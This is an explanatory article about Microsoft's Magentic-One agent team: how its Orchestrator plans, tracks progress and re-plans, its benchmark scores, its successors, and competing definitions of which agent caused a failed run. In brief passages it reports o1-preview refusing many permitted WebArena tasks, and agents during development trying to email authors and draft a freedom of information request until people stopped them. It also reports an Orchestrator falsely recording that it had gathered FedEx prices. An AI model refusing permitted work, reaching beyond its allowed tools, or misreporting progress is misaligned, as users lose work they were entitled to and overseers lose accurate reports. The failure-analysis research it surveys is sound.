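# Magentic-One and orchestrator-led agent teams: how they fail and which agent is blamed

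## How does a team of an orchestrator and specialists work?

Magentic-One is a team of five AI agents that Microsoft Research released as open-source software in November 2024. A user gives the team a task in ordinary language, such as finding a fact on the web or working out a figure from a spreadsheet. One agent, the Orchestrator, makes the plan, assigns the work and decides when the task is done. The other four are specialists: one operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it.

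Teams like this fail often, and it is usually hard to see where a failed run went wrong. A wrong answer may come from a poor plan at the start, or from a web page that an agent misread thirty turns later. Identifying which agent caused a failure, and when, is called failure attribution, and recorded runs of Magentic-One are now among the standard material for studying it. Studies disagree about which agent is most at fault. To follow that disagreement, readers need to know what each agent does and what information it has when it acts.

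### Why divide the work?

A language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot open a web page or run a program. An agent is a language model that works with tools, which are functions that ordinary software performs at the model's request. For example, the model writes a request to open a web address, and the software opens the page and adds the result to the model's context, the text and images from which the model produces its next output. The model then writes another request, and a long task takes many of these rounds.

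Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Magentic-One* for splitting the tools among several agents, partly because a single agent with every tool has to pick from dozens of possible actions each time. In a team, the Orchestrator only picks which agent to call, and that agent then picks from its own short list of actions, such as clicking a button or scrolling the page. The researchers suggest that this may be easier for language models to reason about.

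The researchers also argue that a developer can improve the browsing agent without changing the coding agent, and can add or remove an agent without rewriting the others' instructions. Each agent can also run on whatever model suits it. In one configuration, the researchers used o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, for coding and for the Orchestrator's planning. They kept OpenAI's GPT-4o for browsing, which depends on screenshots, because o1-preview could read only text.

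Magentic-One divides its team by tool, whereas some other designs assign agents office roles such as planner, researcher, data analyst and critic. With those roles, the researcher and the analyst may both need to use a browser and write code, so a developer has to build the same abilities twice. Dividing by tool avoids this duplication. It also means that nearly everything that happens in the browser appears in the record under one agent's name, even if another agent decided to use the browser.

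It is uncertain how much dividing the work among agents helps. Fourney and colleagues believed it was a main reason for their results, but they did not compare the team with a single agent that had the same tools, leaving that to future research.

### The five agents

The Orchestrator writes plans and instructions, reads the specialists' responses, and chooses who acts next. It has no tools for acting on web pages or files. The specialists do not pass work to one another, so every instruction in a run comes from the Orchestrator. The designers considered looser arrangements, in which each agent picks its own successor, and stricter ones, in which the plan is a program the Orchestrator must execute. They left open which arrangement suits which task.

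WebSurfer operates a Chromium-based web browser. For each instruction it performs a single action, such as visiting an address, running a search, clicking or typing, and then reports the new state of the page with a screenshot and a written description. It can also answer a question about a whole document at once, so the Orchestrator does not have to order repeated scrolling. To click on something, WebSurfer matches the instruction to an element in a screenshot on which the software has labelled the page's elements. Fourney and colleagues compare the arrangement to technical support by telephone. The Orchestrator decides what to do but cannot act on the page itself, so it depends on WebSurfer to carry out the action and describe the result.

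FileSurfer does much the same with files. It uses a read-only preview program that converts PDFs, Office documents, images and recordings into Markdown, a simple text format, and it can list and move through folders. The Coder writes programs and analyses what the other agents have collected. It can also revise a program after seeing an error message. The ComputerTerminal runs the Coder's programs and other commands, such as those to install a missing software library.

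The Orchestrator, WebSurfer, FileSurfer and Coder all use a language model, which by default was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The ComputerTerminal does not use one and runs whatever it receives, so a wrong result usually means that the program or its input data was wrong.

None of the five agents is dedicated to checking other agents' results before the team relies on them. The Orchestrator, which also writes the plan and gives the instructions, does most of the checking that takes place.

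### The outer loop: a ledger and a plan

The Orchestrator's work consists of two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop begins when the task arrives. Before planning anything, the Orchestrator writes a task ledger, which is the team's record of what it knows and what it needs. The ledger has four kinds of entry:

- facts that the request states or that the team has verified
- facts to look up, for instance by a web search
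- facts to derive, by running a program or by reasoning
- educated guesses

The guesses are included because language models retain a lot of partly reliable knowledge from training. A model may be able to produce a likely answer to the user's question before any agent has opened a browser. Recording that answer as a guess lets the team fall back on it when stuck or out of time, without treating it as established beforehand.

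Once it has the facts and guesses, the Orchestrator reads a short description of each team member and writes a step-by-step plan that assigns each step to an agent. The plan is ordinary prose, and no software enforces it. Fourney and colleagues liken it to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The plan's text stays in the context and influences what the model does next. An agent that departs from the plan has therefore not necessarily made a mistake.

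The Orchestrator may return to the outer loop and revise the plan several times in one run. A trial is the part of a run between one plan and the next. After each new plan, the system clears every agent's context and resets its state, so the specialists remember nothing from the previous trial. Their earlier findings carry over only if the Orchestrator writes them into the task ledger. If WebSurfer found the right page in the first trial and the Orchestrator left it out of the ledger, WebSurfer may have to find it again.

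### The inner loop: five questions at every turn

Once there is a plan, the inner loop starts. On every pass the Orchestrator answers five questions, and the answers make up the progress ledger:

- Has the team fully met the request?
- Is the team going round in circles?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do or answer?

The Orchestrator answers these questions using the task ledger and the conversation so far. If the answer to the first question is yes, the run ends. Otherwise, the last two answers determine the next step, which is one agent's turn. The Orchestrator sends the instruction, the specialist acts and reports back, and the Orchestrator fills in the progress ledger again.

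Whenever the Orchestrator answers that the team is repeating itself or has stopped making progress, it adds one to a stall counter. In the 2024 experiments, when the count passed two, the Orchestrator left the inner loop and returned to the outer one. There it considered what might have gone wrong, what it had learned and what to try differently, then updated the task ledger and wrote a new plan.

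The threshold lets the team make a few mistakes without starting over. If WebSurfer clicks the wrong link, for example, it can go back and click another. But the counter depends entirely on how the Orchestrator answers these questions, so a team that is moving steadily towards the wrong answer will look as if it is doing well.

A run ends when the Orchestrator judges the task complete or when the team reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of attempts or a maximum time (Fourney and colleagues give the example of 25 minutes). The Orchestrator then reviews the full transcript and the ledger and reports a final answer or, failing that, its best guess. A wrong answer may therefore be a false conclusion that the team reached, or a guess made because the team ran out of time or attempts.

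Most problems took dozens of rounds and model calls, so a single task could cost several dollars and take tens of minutes. Along with the answer, the system returns a trace, the ordered record of the run, which researchers read to look for the cause of a failure.

### One task from request to answer

In the post that announced the system, Fourney and colleagues illustrate the two loops with a task that the agent team completed. The user supplies an image of a Python script and a list of strings. Running the script on the strings produces the web address of a C++ program. The team has to compile and run that program and report the sum of the third and fifth integers.

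A task ledger for this request would list the image and the strings as given facts, the C++ code as a fact to look up, and the web address and the final sum as facts to derive. It would need few guesses. The plan has to run the script before fetching the C++ code, because the script produces the code's address.

In the inner loop the Orchestrator first calls FileSurfer, which opens the image and extracts the script. The Coder analyses the script, and the ComputerTerminal runs it and prints the address. At this point the Orchestrator would record in the progress ledger that the request is not yet met, and that the team is not repeating itself and is making progress. It would also name WebSurfer as the next agent and instruct it to open the address and copy out the code. WebSurfer does so, the Coder analyses the C++ program and the ComputerTerminal runs it. The Orchestrator then judges the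 task complete and gives the sum. In the illustration the specialists take six turns in total, and the Orchestrator does not make a second plan.

The same run could fail if FileSurfer misread one character of the script. The script might still run but print a plausible address for a page that doesn't exist. WebSurfer would then report a missing page. If three attempts made no progress, the stall counter would pass two, and the Orchestrator would clear every agent's context and write a new plan, perhaps one that searches the web for the missing page. Someone reading the trace would first see the problem under WebSurfer's name, three turns after FileSurfer's mistake.

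### Three benchmarks

Fourney and colleagues tested the team on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Many of the tasks in later research on failure come from the same benchmarks.

GAIA is a set of 465 questions for general-purpose assistants, at three levels of difficulty, and many of them need several tools. One question is which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. To answer it, the team has to find every president's birthplace, look up the coordinates, compare them, and give the two names in alphabetical order. A program then checks the team's answer by matching its text to the one correct answer.

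AssistantBench has 214 questions that would take a person several minutes of browsing real websites to answer. One is which supermarkets within two blocks of Lincoln Park in Chicago sell a ready-to-eat salad for less than $15. To answer it, the team has to find the supermarkets on an online map and then look through each one's website. AssistantBench also has a measure called accuracy, which gives partial credit.

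WebArena's 812 tasks instead take place on working copies of typical websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a map, which researchers host themselves. One task is to find the user who made the latest post on a certain forum and count how many of that user's comments have more downvotes than upvotes. Other tasks require a change to the site, such as posting a comment, and a script then checks the site for that change.

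All three benchmarks grade only the outcome of a run. A failing grade shows that something went wrong, but someone has to read the trace to find where.

### The scores, then and now

The experiments took place between August and October 2024. With o1-preview in some of the roles, the team correctly answered 114 of GAIA's 300 test questions, or 38% (95% confidence interval about 32.5% to 43.5%). With GPT-4o in every role, it correctly answered 32%. On AssistantBench, the o1-preview configuration scored 27.7%, though much of that was partial credit, since only 13.3% of its answers matched exactly. On WebArena, the GPT-4o configuration completed 32.8% of the tasks. The researchers gave no WebArena score for the o1-preview configuration because o1-preview refused many of the tasks, including 26% of those on GitLab, a site for managing software projects.

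These were good results for 2024. GPT-4 alone scored about 7% on GAIA, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between Magentic-One and the best systems on the GAIA and AssistantBench leaderboards. Two systems were clearly ahead of it on WebArena. The team still failed 545 of the 812 WebArena tasks, which left many failed runs to study.

Fourney and colleagues also thought that the team competed better on hard tasks than on easy ones. They guessed that planning and delegating help over a long task but add chances for error in a short one. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Their AssistantBench results fit it, but their GAIA results do not. With o1-preview, the team scored slightly higher than the best rival on GAIA's easiest level and lower on the other two.

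Scores on two of the three benchmarks have since risen sharply. The top entry on GAIA's official leaderboard, from June 2026, is slightly above the human score. Lenovo's *Lemon Agent Technical Report* (2026) had already reported 91.4% in February. For WebArena, *cotomi Act* (2026) describes a web agent that scored 80.4% on the 179 tasks that people had also attempted, slightly above their 78.2%. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) reports 73.9% for its largest model on WebArena-Verified, a version of the benchmark that also has 812 tasks. Scores on AssistantBench appear to have risen less, but there is less evidence. The leaderboard in Princeton HAL's *AssistantBench* covers only the 33 public validation questions, and its newest model dates from September 2025.

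| Benchmark | Magentic-One, 2024 | People | Later system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 38.0% (300 test questions) | 92% | 93.4% (test questions, June 2026) |
| AssistantBench, accuracy | 27.7% (181 test questions) | no figure | 38.8% (33 validation questions, 2025 model) |
| WebArena | 32.8% (812 tasks) | 78.2% (179 tasks) | 75.7% (812 tasks, May 2026) |

The table shows how old the evidence is. A failed run from 2024 comes from a team that got most of its tasks wrong, using models that are now far behind. A current model would probably avoid some of its mistakes. The table cannot show how well an orchestrator with specialists would do today, because the later systems differ from Magentic-One in their models, tools and often their whole design.

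### What became of the design

Microsoft built Magentic-One on AutoGen, its open-source framework for teams of agents. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, the company stopped adding features to AutoGen when it released a replacement, Microsoft Agent Framework, and promised only fixes and security updates. The *AutoGen* README now describes AutoGen as community managed and directs new users to Agent Framework.

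Magentic-One's design has outlasted its original software. AutoGen already included a second version, in a library called AgentChat, whose Orchestrator can direct any agents a developer supplies, even a single one. By default, Microsoft's source code for that version stops a run after 20 turns. The original team needed dozens of rounds for most problems, so this limit could cut off many runs. Two studies of "Magentic-One" may therefore be about rather different teams.

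Agent Framework offers the same method under the name Magentic orchestration. Microsoft declared it stable for both of the framework's programming languages in a July post, *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026). The Orchestrator is now called a "manager", but it still keeps a progress ledger with the same five questions, counts stalls and re-plans. Its standard prompts come from the 2024 paper. A developer can have a person approve each plan before work starts. The developer also chooses the specialists, and Microsoft warns in the documentation that nobody has tested how well the method works with a team of agents other than the original. The documentation's example uses a "researcher" and a "coder", which is closer to the office-style division of work that the designers of Magentic-One argued against.

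Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* (2025) presents a prototype in which the user joins a team of an Orchestrator, a WebSurfer, a Coder and a FileSurfer. The user can edit the plan, take over the browser and approve risky actions. WebSurfer can now take several actions in response to one request, where the original took one, and the Coder now runs its own programs.

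Working alone, Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of 162 GAIA validation tasks, about the same as Magentic-One with the same model, GPT-4o. The rate rose to 51.9% when Microsoft Research let it consult a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written plan for solving each task and was told not to reveal the answer. The rate was 42.6% when the simulated user had no plan but ran on a stronger model. Better planning doesn't explain all of the improvement, because part of it came from the simulated user answering when the team gave no answer. Still, the team asked for help in only 10% of tasks when the simulated user had the plan and 4.3% when it ran on the stronger model.

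*MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* (Microsoft Research, May 2026) introduced MagenticLite, the current successor to Magentic-One. It also pairs an orchestrator with a specialist, but each uses a small model trained for its role, whereas Magentic-One gave general-purpose models different instructions. MagenticBrain, the orchestrator, has 14 billion parameters and plans, writes code and delegates. Fara1.5, which comes in three sizes, operates the browser. MagenticBrain's training data included examples of handing over a browser task, waiting for the result and resuming work.

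MagenticLite also plans step by step as it works, and its software summarizes earlier exchanges to keep each model's context short. Microsoft Research has given the Coder's work to the orchestrator, so a faulty program that would count as the Coder's error in a 2024 trace would count as the orchestrator's error in MagenticLite.

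## What does it mean to say that one agent caused a failure?

A failed run usually contains several mistakes, and most of them do no lasting harm. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked every error they could find in 50 failed runs. They found 381, or seven to eight per run on average, and judged only one in each run critical. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 62%, and another 31% persisted to the end. The rest, such as a miscount that no later step used, were not repaired but had no effect.

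Finding an agent that made a mistake is therefore easy, but saying that it caused the failure requires a rule for choosing among the mistakes. Researchers have proposed several rules, and people who agree on what each agent did can still blame different agents if they use different rules.

### An invented run

Suppose a user asks which of a city's swimming pools open before 7 a.m. on Sundays and have step-free access. Park, Mill and Harbour open that early on Sundays, but Harbour has steps at the entrance, so the right answer is Park and Mill. Two other pools, Castle and Station, open before 7 a.m. only on Saturdays. Castle has step-free access and Station does not. The run goes like this:

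1. The Orchestrator plans to find the pools that open before 7 a.m. on Sundays. The plan leaves out step-free access.
2. The Orchestrator tells WebSurfer to search for the city's pool timetable.
3. WebSurfer runs the search and reports the results.
4. The Orchestrator tells WebSurfer to open the timetable.
5. WebSurfer opens it.
6. The Orchestrator tells WebSurfer to scroll down to the opening times.
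7. WebSurfer scrolls down, and the column headings move off the screen.
8. The Orchestrator asks which pools open before 7 a.m. on Sundays.
9. WebSurfer reads the Saturday column by mistake and reports Castle and Station.
10. The Orchestrator marks the request as met and answers "Castle and Station".

The mistakes are at steps 1, 9 and 10. The answer has four errors, because it includes two wrong pools and misses two right ones. The table shows what would happen if someone corrected one mistake and the agents otherwise behaved as before.

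| Mistake corrected | Final answer | Errors in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Castle, Station | 4 |
| Step 1: the plan includes step-free access | Castle | 3 |
| Step 9: WebSurfer reads the Sunday column | Park, Mill, Harbour | 1 |
| Step 10: the Orchestrator notices that nobody checked access | Castle | 3 |

No single correction is enough as long as WebSurfer misreads the timetable or nobody checks access.

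### The earliest correction that would save the run

Most later work starts from a definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs with human labels, 58 of them from Magentic-One. Let τ stand for a trace, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. To test the action that agent i took at step t, replace it with a correct action and leave all earlier steps alone. Call the changed run τ(i,t). The pair (i,t) is a decisive error if the change turns failure into success:

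Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If several pairs qualify, the earliest one takes the blame.

The result depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues specify that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". In the swimming pool run, if someone corrected the plan at step 1, every later step would then go right and the team would answer "Park and Mill". The Orchestrator is therefore responsible, at step 1. If the later actions were not adjusted, no step in the table would qualify, so no agent would be responsible under the definition.

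Taken literally, the adjustment counts harmless errors as decisive. Suppose the plan had been sound, and WebSurfer had mistyped the search at step 3 and then retyped it, so the typo did no harm. If someone corrected the typo and every later action was correct too, the run would succeed, so the typo would still count as the decisive error. On this reading, the earliest decisive error in any achievable task is the first mistake. That is a poor guide to causes, since agents repair so many of their mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) treats the first mistake as a separate idea because a run can contain one and still succeed.

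On a milder reading, the later agents respond to the corrected step but can still make unrelated mistakes. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses re-runs to find out what they would do. A model that knows the right answer proposes a small correction to each step in turn, starting from the first, and the search stops at the first correction that makes the run succeed. In the swimming pool example, the result would depend on whether WebSurfer happened to read the Sunday column on the re-run. If it did, correcting the plan would appear to have fixed everything, and the Orchestrator would be blamed for both problems.

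Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that re-running from an early step gives every later step another chance to go right, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which a fresh decision still measurably changes the outcome. In the swimming pool run, that could be step 10 if the Orchestrator, given a second chance, sometimes sent WebSurfer back to the timetable. The evidence for this method is still thin, because Shah validated it on small artificial examples with a known cause.

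The people who labelled Who&When worked from the logs, without re-running anything, and followed a written guideline that differs from the formula. They had to choose the agent that made "the most serious mistake", with "some subjectivity" allowed, and had to name one agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. They then chose one of that agent's steps. In the swimming pool run, an annotator could reasonably choose WebSurfer, because its misreading did the most damage to the answer, whereas under the formula the choice is the Orchestrator. Much of the later research treats these labels as the correct answers.

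### The point where failure becomes inevitable

A second definition looks for the moment when the run was lost. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, present TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs that includes 91 from Magentic-One. They define the failure step as the earliest one after which every feasible continuation fails. In the notation above, it is the smallest t for which

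Z(steps 1 to t, followed by c) = 1 for every feasible continuation c

The agent that acts at that step is responsible. Chen and colleagues add a rule that a mistake remains recoverable as long as a later agent still has the job of catching it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later, they attribute the failure to the verifier.

In the swimming pool run, the team could still have recovered until step 10. The Orchestrator could have compared WebSurfer's report with the request, seen that no agent had checked access, and sent WebSurfer back to the timetable, where it might have noticed the headings. So the Orchestrator is responsible here too, but for accepting the answer at step 10 rather than for the plan at step 1. A count of blamed agents would treat the two verdicts as the same, even though a developer would look at the planning instructions for an error at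 step 1 and at the check on whether the task is done for an error at step 10.

Researchers sometimes conflate the two definitions. *CORRECT* (2025) describes decisive errors as ones that make success impossible, but its formula identifies steps whose correction would lead to success. Under the generous reading of that formula, the faulty plan at step 1 counts as a decisive error, even though the team could still have succeeded after it.

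It is hard to say when a failure became inevitable, because language models sample their output. The same agent can act differently on the same input, so at almost any step there is some small chance of recovery. Strictly speaking, failure would become inevitable only when the team gives its final answer. In Magentic-One the Orchestrator gives that answer, so it would be responsible for nearly every wrong one. Annotators can avoid this result by asking whether an agent had a realistic chance to correct the error and a duty to do so, but the formula includes neither condition. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, more cautiously calls an error unrecoverable only "empirically", which means that no recovery was observed, though one may have been possible.

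Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replace inevitability with a probability. Let V(t) be the chance that the run succeeds if the agent continues from the end of step t with its remaining budget. V(0) is the chance of success at the start. The loss at each step, and that step's share of the responsibility, are then

loss(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

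share(t) = loss(t) / V(0)

In a failed run, the team's chance of success ends at zero, so the steps' shares of the blame add up to one. A step that raises that chance gets a negative share.

Suppose the team in the example starts with a 40% chance of success. The chance falls to 30% after the incomplete plan, to 10% after the misreading and to zero after the final answer. WebSurfer's misreading then accounts for 50% of the total drop, and the Orchestrator's two mistakes account for 25% each. WebSurfer made the worst single mistake, but the two agents are equally responsible overall. Shen and colleagues also define a point of no return, after which they are statistically confident that the chance of success stays at or below 15%. If enough re-runs confirmed the 10% figure, the point of no return would be step 9, and WebSurfer would be the responsible agent. Under the strict definition of inevitability,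 failure becomes inevitable at step 10, and the Orchestrator is responsible.

Measuring these chances takes many re-runs. Shen and colleagues, who studied single coding agents rather than teams, needed an average of 331 for each failed run. They also asked judge models to mark the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall.

The measure can also miss a mistake, because it compares an agent with its own usual behaviour. If WebSurfer misread this timetable every time, the team's chance of success would already be close to zero before step 9, and the misreading would cause no drop. Shen and colleagues accept this. They call a task "doomed" if the agent completes it at most one time in eight, and hold that such a task has no failure point to locate. That would seriously limit the measure's use on Magentic-One, which failed most of its benchmark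 tasks in 2024.

### When no single correction is enough

The table for the swimming pool run shows a problem for any definition that depends on one correction turning failure into success. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, address it directly. If one correction would rescue the run, they use the first definition. If several errors contribute and no single correction is enough, the decisive error is the one whose correction reduces the failure most. With L as a measure of how bad the outcome is, this is the step with the largest value of

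L(τ) − L(τ(i,t))

Correcting WebSurfer's misreading at step 9 reduces the errors in the answer from four to one, while correcting either of the Orchestrator's mistakes leaves three. WebSurfer is therefore responsible for the failure.

This definition works only if some failures are worse than others. For a list, counting wrong and missing pools is a natural measure. But GAIA accepts only an exact answer, so under its scoring each of the three corrections still leaves the run a failure, and none ranks above another. Wang and colleagues instead measure how close the outcome is in meaning to the right answer, which makes more sense for a sentence than for a date or a sum. Their test also departs from their definition, because it estimates the combined effect of all the corrections up to a certain step rather than the effect of one. They correct every step up to that point, keep the later steps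 as recorded, and have a model predict the outcome.

In the opposite case, a run fails only if two agents both make errors. Suppose WebSurfer reports a false figure and a checker misses it. Correcting either error would have prevented the failure, so each looks fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. In an artificial run where failure required two errors, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the steps containing them and about zero to an irrelevant third step. Such a split describes shared responsibility better than naming a single agent does, but researchers can't check it against a benchmark that records only one agent per run.

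### Several attributions can be valid at once

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement of a single answer about what caused a failure. They argue that whether a step is a mistake depends on what the analyst thinks the team should have done. In their example, agents start by writing code. One analyst expects the team to search the web first and calls that step a failure. Another considers starting with code acceptable and places the failure at a later step.

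An attribution is then a set of steps, each with a reason:

F(τ) = {(t₁, r₁), (t₂, r₂), …}

All of the pairs can be valid at the same time, even if they involve different agents. For the swimming pool run, the set could contain step 1 because the plan dropped a condition, step 9 because WebSurfer read the wrong column, and step 10 because the Orchestrator did not check the answer against the request.

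MP-Bench, by In and colleagues, is a collection of 289 runs, 169 of them from Magentic-One. Three experts independently judged every step, explained each failure they saw and described what the agent should have done. The benchmark ranks steps by how many experts marked them, so that a developer can start with the clearest failures. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked only 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8% and just one marked 56.1%.

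These figures support the argument, but less strongly than they seem to. The experts were told to mark every incorrect action, including repeated ones, which is a broader task than choosing the error that decided the run's outcome. People can disagree about many small mistakes and still agree on which error was decisive. When only one expert marked an action, the other two may also have overlooked it rather than held a different view of how to do the task.

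Experiments that change a run and observe the result give better evidence that it can have several valid attributions. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that several changes could each repair the same failed run. They call the search for a single responsible step or agent "often ill-posed", partly because a Magentic-One run can contain several trials. In one Who&When run, the team first tried to reach a page by scrolling and then, after a new plan, by using a calendar, and each attempt failed through its own error. Choosing the earliest error points to the first trial, while choosing the error that made failure inevitable points to the last.

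The calendar attempt also shows two agents failing together. The Orchestrator told WebSurfer to click a control that did not exist, and WebSurfer clicked an unrelated control instead of reporting the problem.

### Three things that "blame" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word to ask where the error began, which agent should have caught it, and what would be easiest to fix.

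*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines the origin of an error as the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. It distinguishes this from the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, because the two "answer different questions". A failure can also have more than one origin. In the swimming pool run, the Orchestrator omitted a condition at step 1, and WebSurfer introduced the wrong day at step 9.

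Which agent should have caught an error depends on each agent's job and the information it had. The Orchestrator had the user's request, so it should have noticed that no agent had checked access. It had much less chance of noticing the wrong day, because the column headings were off the screen when WebSurfer read the timetable. To judge this fairly, an investigator needs a full trace, which records what each agent received. An output-only trace would show the Orchestrator accepting a wrong answer, but not whether it could have known the answer was wrong.

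The easiest fix may be to change an agent that did nothing wrong at the step in question. At step 8, the Orchestrator asked WebSurfer a clear question. If it had also asked for the column heading above each opening time, WebSurfer would probably have scrolled back up and found the right column. Ma and colleagues made this kind of change in their experiments. They edited only the Orchestrator's plans and instructions, because improving WebSurfer, for example by letting it search within a page, would have meant rebuilding part of the system. When such an edit makes a run succeed, the developer has found an easy repair, but WebSurfer may still have made the original mistake.

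## How does the orchestrator go wrong?

The Orchestrator can fail at each of its jobs, from the first plan to the final answer, and one long run shows several of these failures. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reproduces a condensed trace of the run, taken from Who&When. The user wants the cheapest way to mail a DVD from Hartford, Connecticut, to Colombia by FedEx, DHL or USPS, and after 73 steps the team has no price from any of them.

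### Plans and false facts

The Orchestrator may leave out a condition when it breaks the task into parts, as in the swimming pool run, or put the parts in an order that cannot work. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), which tests agents in company roles, describes a lead agent that called in a quality-assurance agent before that agent could succeed.

A plan can also rest on a bad strategy. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) annotates 44 failed Magentic-One runs from Who&When. In one, the team needed an arrival time for a particular date, and WebSurfer kept failing to find it. From step 66 the Orchestrator tried to get the answer by email instead, and it returned to that idea at least seven more times by step 101. Fourney and colleagues saw similar behaviour during development, when agents tried to email textbook authors and once drafted a freedom of information request. These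 attempts failed because the agents lacked the tools or accounts, or because human observers stopped them.

A bad plan alone does not often cause a run to fail. The Orchestrator can replace it before it does lasting harm. Barke and colleagues looked for the first mistake from which the team did not recover in each of the 44 runs. In only four runs, that mistake was a plan that misread the user's goal.

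The Orchestrator also decides what the task ledger records as fact, and it can be wrong. In another of the 44 runs, it wrongly assumed that an agent had downloaded a PDF and planned the next steps around the file.

Something similar happened in the DVD run, where WebSurfer was told to look up DHL but opened the FedEx rate calculator at step 8 and returned an empty form. The Orchestrator then recorded that "we have gathered information for FedEx". Human annotators blamed the failure on WebSurfer's action at step 8. The Orchestrator later described the FedEx form as only partly filled in, so it had evidently noticed that the price was missing. The commentary on the trace therefore exaggerates in saying that every later turn built on the false entry.

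### The wrong specialist

A few steps later the Orchestrator told an agent called the Assistant to get the USPS rates. The Assistant seems to be this trace's name for the Coder, which writes programs but has no browser. The next ledger entry again listed the rates as missing.

Sometimes the Orchestrator plans to use the right specialist but never calls it. *AgentX* (2025) tested Magentic-One with a different set of specialists, including one that saves files. This agent was supposed to save a summary at the end, but in some failed runs the Orchestrator never called it. In others, the Orchestrator called the file agent, but it didn't use its writing tool. The user gets no file either way, so only the trace can show which agent was at fault.

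Fourney and colleagues suspect that the Orchestrator gets distracted when its team includes specialists the task does not need. But it can also pick a suitable agent after another one fails. In one run that Barke and colleagues describe, WebSurfer could not download and search a PDF, and the Orchestrator gave the job to FileSurfer, which was better suited to it. The run failed later for a different reason.

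### Repeated instructions and late re-planning

After its first re-plan in the DVD run, the Orchestrator told WebSurfer to open the USPS price calculator and enter the DVD's details. WebSurfer could take only one action per instruction. It clicked "International", received the same instruction and clicked "International" again. Later the Orchestrator twice told it to select Colombia and enter the package's size and weight, and both times WebSurfer only clicked the country field. Smaller instructions, such as "type Colombia in this field", might have got the team further.

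Repeating an instruction helps when the fault is temporary. *OrchestraBench* (2026) planted five kinds of fault in a chain of arithmetic tasks run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 30 runs for each kind. Retrying fixed failed tool calls, but it never rescued a run in which the context contained false information, two agents' results conflicted or an agent had acted too early. The planted fault was still there on each retry, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could never recover. The fault also remains when Magentic-One's Orchestrator repeats a faulty instruction word for word.

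The stall counter was slow to end such loops in the DVD run. The Orchestrator recorded a loop with no progress early on but re-planned only at steps 37 and 68. In between, it once judged that the team was on the right track because WebSurfer had found a link to the calculator.

Re-planning can also set the team back, since it clears every agent's context. Just before step 37, the FedEx form had Hartford and Colombia filled in. The new plan switched to USPS, and the team never went back to the form. At step 69, the Orchestrator planned to restart the USPS calculator from scratch, an approach that had just failed.

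### Stopping too early and answering badly

Another trace in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* concerns a puzzle about coins hidden in three boxes. The team wrote a script in which the player always guesses the number of coins in the smallest box. When the script crashed, the team fixed the bug without questioning the strategy. The script then ran without errors and the team stopped at its answer of $3,000, but the right answer was $16,000.

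The annotation blames the Orchestrator for the strategy. However, most steps under the Orchestrator's name in this trace contain scripts, while those under the Coder's name contain ledger entries, so the two names appear to be swapped. If they are, the Coder chose the strategy and the Orchestrator accepted the result too soon.

The Orchestrator's last-resort guess may also be wrong even when a specialist has found the right answer. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens in Magentic-One. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 219 traces in which the last stage gave a wrong answer although the agents had supplied better signals, but most of those systems have agents debate one another. In the run with the missing PDF, a content filter blocked the team at step 51 and the Orchestrator gave an unsupported final answer, but the run had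 already gone wrong because of the false belief about the download.

### Microsoft's count of error types

Single traces show how a failure happens, not how common it is. Fourney and colleagues wanted a count, but reading hundreds of long logs by hand would have been too slow, so they automated the work with GPT-4o:

1. For each task, GPT-4o turned the log into a post-mortem, a document that names the root cause of the failure and any contributing factors.
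2. GPT-4o gave each post-mortem a few short labels, or codes, without a list to choose from.
3. It merged similar codes in batches, over and over, until the set settled or reached a limit on the number of rounds. A random sample of 200 logs supplied the starting codes.
4. The researchers applied the final codes to all the post-mortems.

The logs came from the validation tasks of all three benchmarks and from both team configurations. The table lists the seven most frequent codes in the order they appear in the published code book. The last column is an interpretation, because the codes do not specify an agent.

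| Code | Behaviour | Who could be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent inefficient actions | Repeating what has already failed | Orchestrator or any specialist |
| Insufficient verification steps | Accepting results without checking them | Mainly the Orchestrator |
| Underutilized resource options | Ignoring a better tool or source | Orchestrator or WebSurfer |
| Inefficient navigation attempts | Opening the wrong menus, tabs or links | Mainly WebSurfer |
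| Ineffective team communication | Vague instructions or incomplete reports | Orchestrator or any specialist |
| Neglected error notifications | Carrying on despite error messages | Orchestrator or any specialist |
| Flawed technical implementations | Faulty programs or queries | Mainly the Coder |

The main text of the paper has the same top two as the code book but puts inefficient navigation third. The code book's order reflects the samples that the codes came from, which may explain the difference.

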